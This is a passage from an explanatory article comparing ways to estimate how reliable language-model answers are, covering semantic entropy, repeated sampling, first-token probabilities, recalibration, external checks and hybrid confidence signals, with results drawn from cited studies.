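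Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691, and P(True) scored 0.698. The models date from the time of Llama 2, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The grouping can also be wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" on one attempt and "1 October 1998" on others, the method put these in separate groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

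A long text needs an extra step, because a model that rewrites a biography may cover someone's family on one attempt and their career on the next. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

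### Errors that the model repeats

An entropy of zero can mean that the model knows the answer or that it makes the same mistake every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text. The persistent errors in Tran's experiments are of this kind, and starting a fresh chat fixed none of them.

Models often give the same wrong answer repeatedly on hard questions. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate course had models answer the same questions 50 times each. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave one answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent in only 62% of cases, and was wrong in 36% of them. The two models were about equally accurate overall, so GPT-4.1's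 greater consistency was misleading. Some questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key, which inflates these error rates.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order only 56% of the time. Shuffling the options between attempts would therefore be an easy way to expose some false agreement.

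Asking a different model is not a fully independent check, because two models can make the same mistake. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 of the questions. Both were wrong on 14, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as expected by chance. The two models gave the same answer on at most 63% of the questions, so at least a third of their shared answers were wrong.

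Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation, though it need not take 50 attempts. In Ding's data, stopping as soon as a consensus appeared cut the average to about 20 attempts without increasing errors.

### Token probabilities

A model that is torn between answers often shows it at the first word. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the 100 most probable tokens at the point where the answer begins, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate

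first-token confidence = 1 − entropy / ln 100

The score is 1 if all the probability is on one token. If two tokens have 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 and the score is 0.85, even though the model would start its answer with each token half the time. The score is useful for ranking answers, but it is not the chance that an answer is right.

Anyone who runs an open model can read these probabilities, but commercial developers restrict access to them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a request for token probabilities returns an error unless reasoning is switched off. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *model guidance*, so if the same rule applies, that model's token probabilities are unavailable.

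Reasoning also changes what the probabilities measure. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested open models that answer questions about images. In one case, the right answer was 2 inches and the model answered 3. The probability of "3" rose as the reasoning approached that answer, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. By the time the model writes its answer, the reasoning already implies it, so a high probability shows mainly that the answer fits the reasoning. Agreement between attempts remained a good signal of whether the answer was right, presumably because separate attempts can reach different answers.

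*How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes a similar problem. In one type of failure, the model settles on a line of reasoning early, and its uncertainty about later tokens is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed.

Length also makes it hard to turn token probabilities into a confidence score. If a solution has 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, multiplying them gives 0.00004 and averaging them gives 0.99, and neither is a sensible estimate of the chance that the solution is right. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, measured the calibration of such scores on sets of mathematics problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The average token probability had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.424, about what a model would get by claiming 92% confidence every time. Stated confidence did somewhat better, at 0.350.

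Li and colleagues instead run a second model over the same solution and count the tokens where the two models' predictions differ sharply. Confidence starts at 95% and drops by 9 points for each such token, but never falls below 5%. This method had an ECE of 0.130. It can also compare two open models on a solution that a third model wrote, which requires the full text of the solution but not the third model's probabilities. The confidence scale may fit less well when the share of correct answers is far from half.

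### Correcting the number from past answers

A user who has checked enough of a model's answers can work out how often it is right when it states a given confidence. If 140 of 200 answers given with "90%" confidence were right, the user should read the next "90%" on the same kind of question as 70%, an adjustment called *recalibration*. The estimate's margin of error is about 6 points with 200 answers and about 20 points with 20.

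With fewer marked answers, it is safer to fit one adjustment for the whole scale. A common choice is *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of every confidence value by the same number *T*:

ln(new / (1 − new)) = ln(old / (1 − old)) / T

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) applies temperature scaling to token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, after fitting the temperature, *T*, on a fifth of the answers. With a *T* of 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, and 60% becomes 55%.

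Recalibration can't create discrimination, as Model A in the ten-answer example showed. Gemma 3 4B is a real case. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the untrained model stated confidence at the top of its scale on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% right. Reading its usual number as 57% would remove almost all of the calibration error, but nearly every answer would still have the same rating. Recalibration can reverse the order of two ratings if answers at "80%" have been right more often than answers at "90%", but it can't separate two answers with the same rating. A probe of Gemma's middle layer did find the missing information, with an AUROC of 0.837, whereas the stated numbers were close to chance.

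A correction learned on one task may not suit another. If a correction lowers a model's "90%" to 70%, but those answers are right only 40% of the time on a harder task, the corrected figure is still 30 points too high. The evidence on how often this happens is mostly indirect. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found that the token-probability cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones varied widely between sets of factual questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained a predictor on answers marked right or wrong, and it did worse on kinds of question it had not been trained on.

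Even on a familiar task, the gain from a fitted cut-off can be smaller than it looks. In Ni and colleagues' test, ChatGPT labelled its own answers "certain" or "uncertain", and the labels matched whether the answers were correct 52.5% of the time. A fitted cut-off on token probabilities raised this to 67.4%. But ChatGPT got only 42.3% of the answers right, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have matched 57.7% of the time. The cut-off beat that baseline by 9.7 percentage points.

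A new version of a model also needs a new correction, since stated confidence can change as sharply as it did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Checking outside the model

Checking an answer against a program, a database or a document can catch an error the model makes every time, because the result of the check doesn't depend on the model's weights. OpenAI advises developers to have GPT-5.2 use tools in preference to its own knowledge when a task needs current data or refers to specific record numbers, web addresses or document titles.

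Running code can still produce a wrong answer if the model puts a wrong value into the program. One of OpenAI's examples asks GPT-5.2 to use code to find the area of a circle whose radius is the number of r's in "blueberry". If the program counts the letters, it gets a radius of 2 and an area of 12.57. If the model miscounts and writes a radius of 3 into the program, the program returns 28.27 with no error message. A user who sees that the model ran code should therefore look at which parts of the problem the code worked out.

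Tests of a program have a similar limit, since they reveal only errors that occur on the inputs someone tried. A lookup works best when the records are nearly complete. The court clerk's failed search for a party named Varghese was strong evidence because an appeals court keeps a list of its own cases. A failed web search for an obscure report is much weaker evidence. A second document adds little if its author copied the first, or if it exists only because someone cited a fake, as some Google Scholar entries do.

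### Comparing the methods on the same questions

Gabriel and Wang compared three of these signals on 1,000 short factual questions from each of two sets, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models.

| Signal | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
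| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |

First-token confidence did at least as well as agreement with a fraction of the computation, though its lead was statistically reliable in only three of the six combinations of model and question set. Stated confidence came last on average, but its performance varied by model. On TriviaQA it scored 0.614 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.774 for Qwen2.5-7B, where it slightly beat first-token confidence.

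For reasoning models, stated confidence compares much better. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They also tried a hybrid signal:

hybrid = ½ × share of answers that agree + ½ × average stated confidence of those answers

Suppose a model answers twice, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%. If the answers agree, the hybrid score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925. If they differ and the user keeps the first answer, the hybrid score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. The table gives average AUROCs.

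| Signal | Answers generated | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Hybrid | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

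The hybrid of agreement and stated confidence did better with two answers than either signal alone did with eight. Agreement is weak with two answers partly because it can only be 50% or 100%, so it gives the same score to the many questions on which both answers agree. Stated confidence helps rank those questions. The weighting hardly mattered, as long as neither signal had zero weight.

Combining signals helps most when they carry different information. In Gabriel and Wang's test, first-token confidence and agreement had a correlation of 0.67, and adding agreement raised the AUROC of first-token confidence by only 0.021. Del and colleagues found that stated confidence and agreement were least alike with few samples, which is also when combining them helped most. Stated confidence and token probabilities may be another useful pair, since *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues,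 2024) found an average correlation of only 0.42 between them for GPT-4. But two signals can also differ because one is mostly noise.

The two comparisons don't settle which method is best overall, because Del and colleagues didn't test token probabilities and Gabriel and Wang didn't test reasoning models. Kumaran's results suggest that the ranking of methods may depend on whether the model reasons, since token probabilities consistently led only in models without reasoning.

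Confidence scores that rank answers better can still be poorly calibrated. Wang and colleagues had a model answer each question several times, then averaged the confidence it stated when giving its most common answer. The average still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18 on mathematics and 0.31 on other questions. Adding CalibSFT, their method for training a model to state its confidence, reduced these to 0.10 and 0.18.

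### When the stated number is still worth having

A reasoning model can take thousands of tokens to answer, so each extra attempt takes a lot of computation, and its token probabilities may be unavailable. The confidence it states may then be the only indication a user can get from one reply of how reliable that answer is. Simply asking for it is usually enough. When Del and colleagues told the models to check their reasoning first, or had them reread it and rate it in a second pass, the AUROC changed little and sometimes fell. Using the extra computation to answer the question a second time worked better.

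How well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones depends on the subject. When each model gave a single answer, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.79 on engineering questions and 0.57 on law questions, which is only slightly better than chance.
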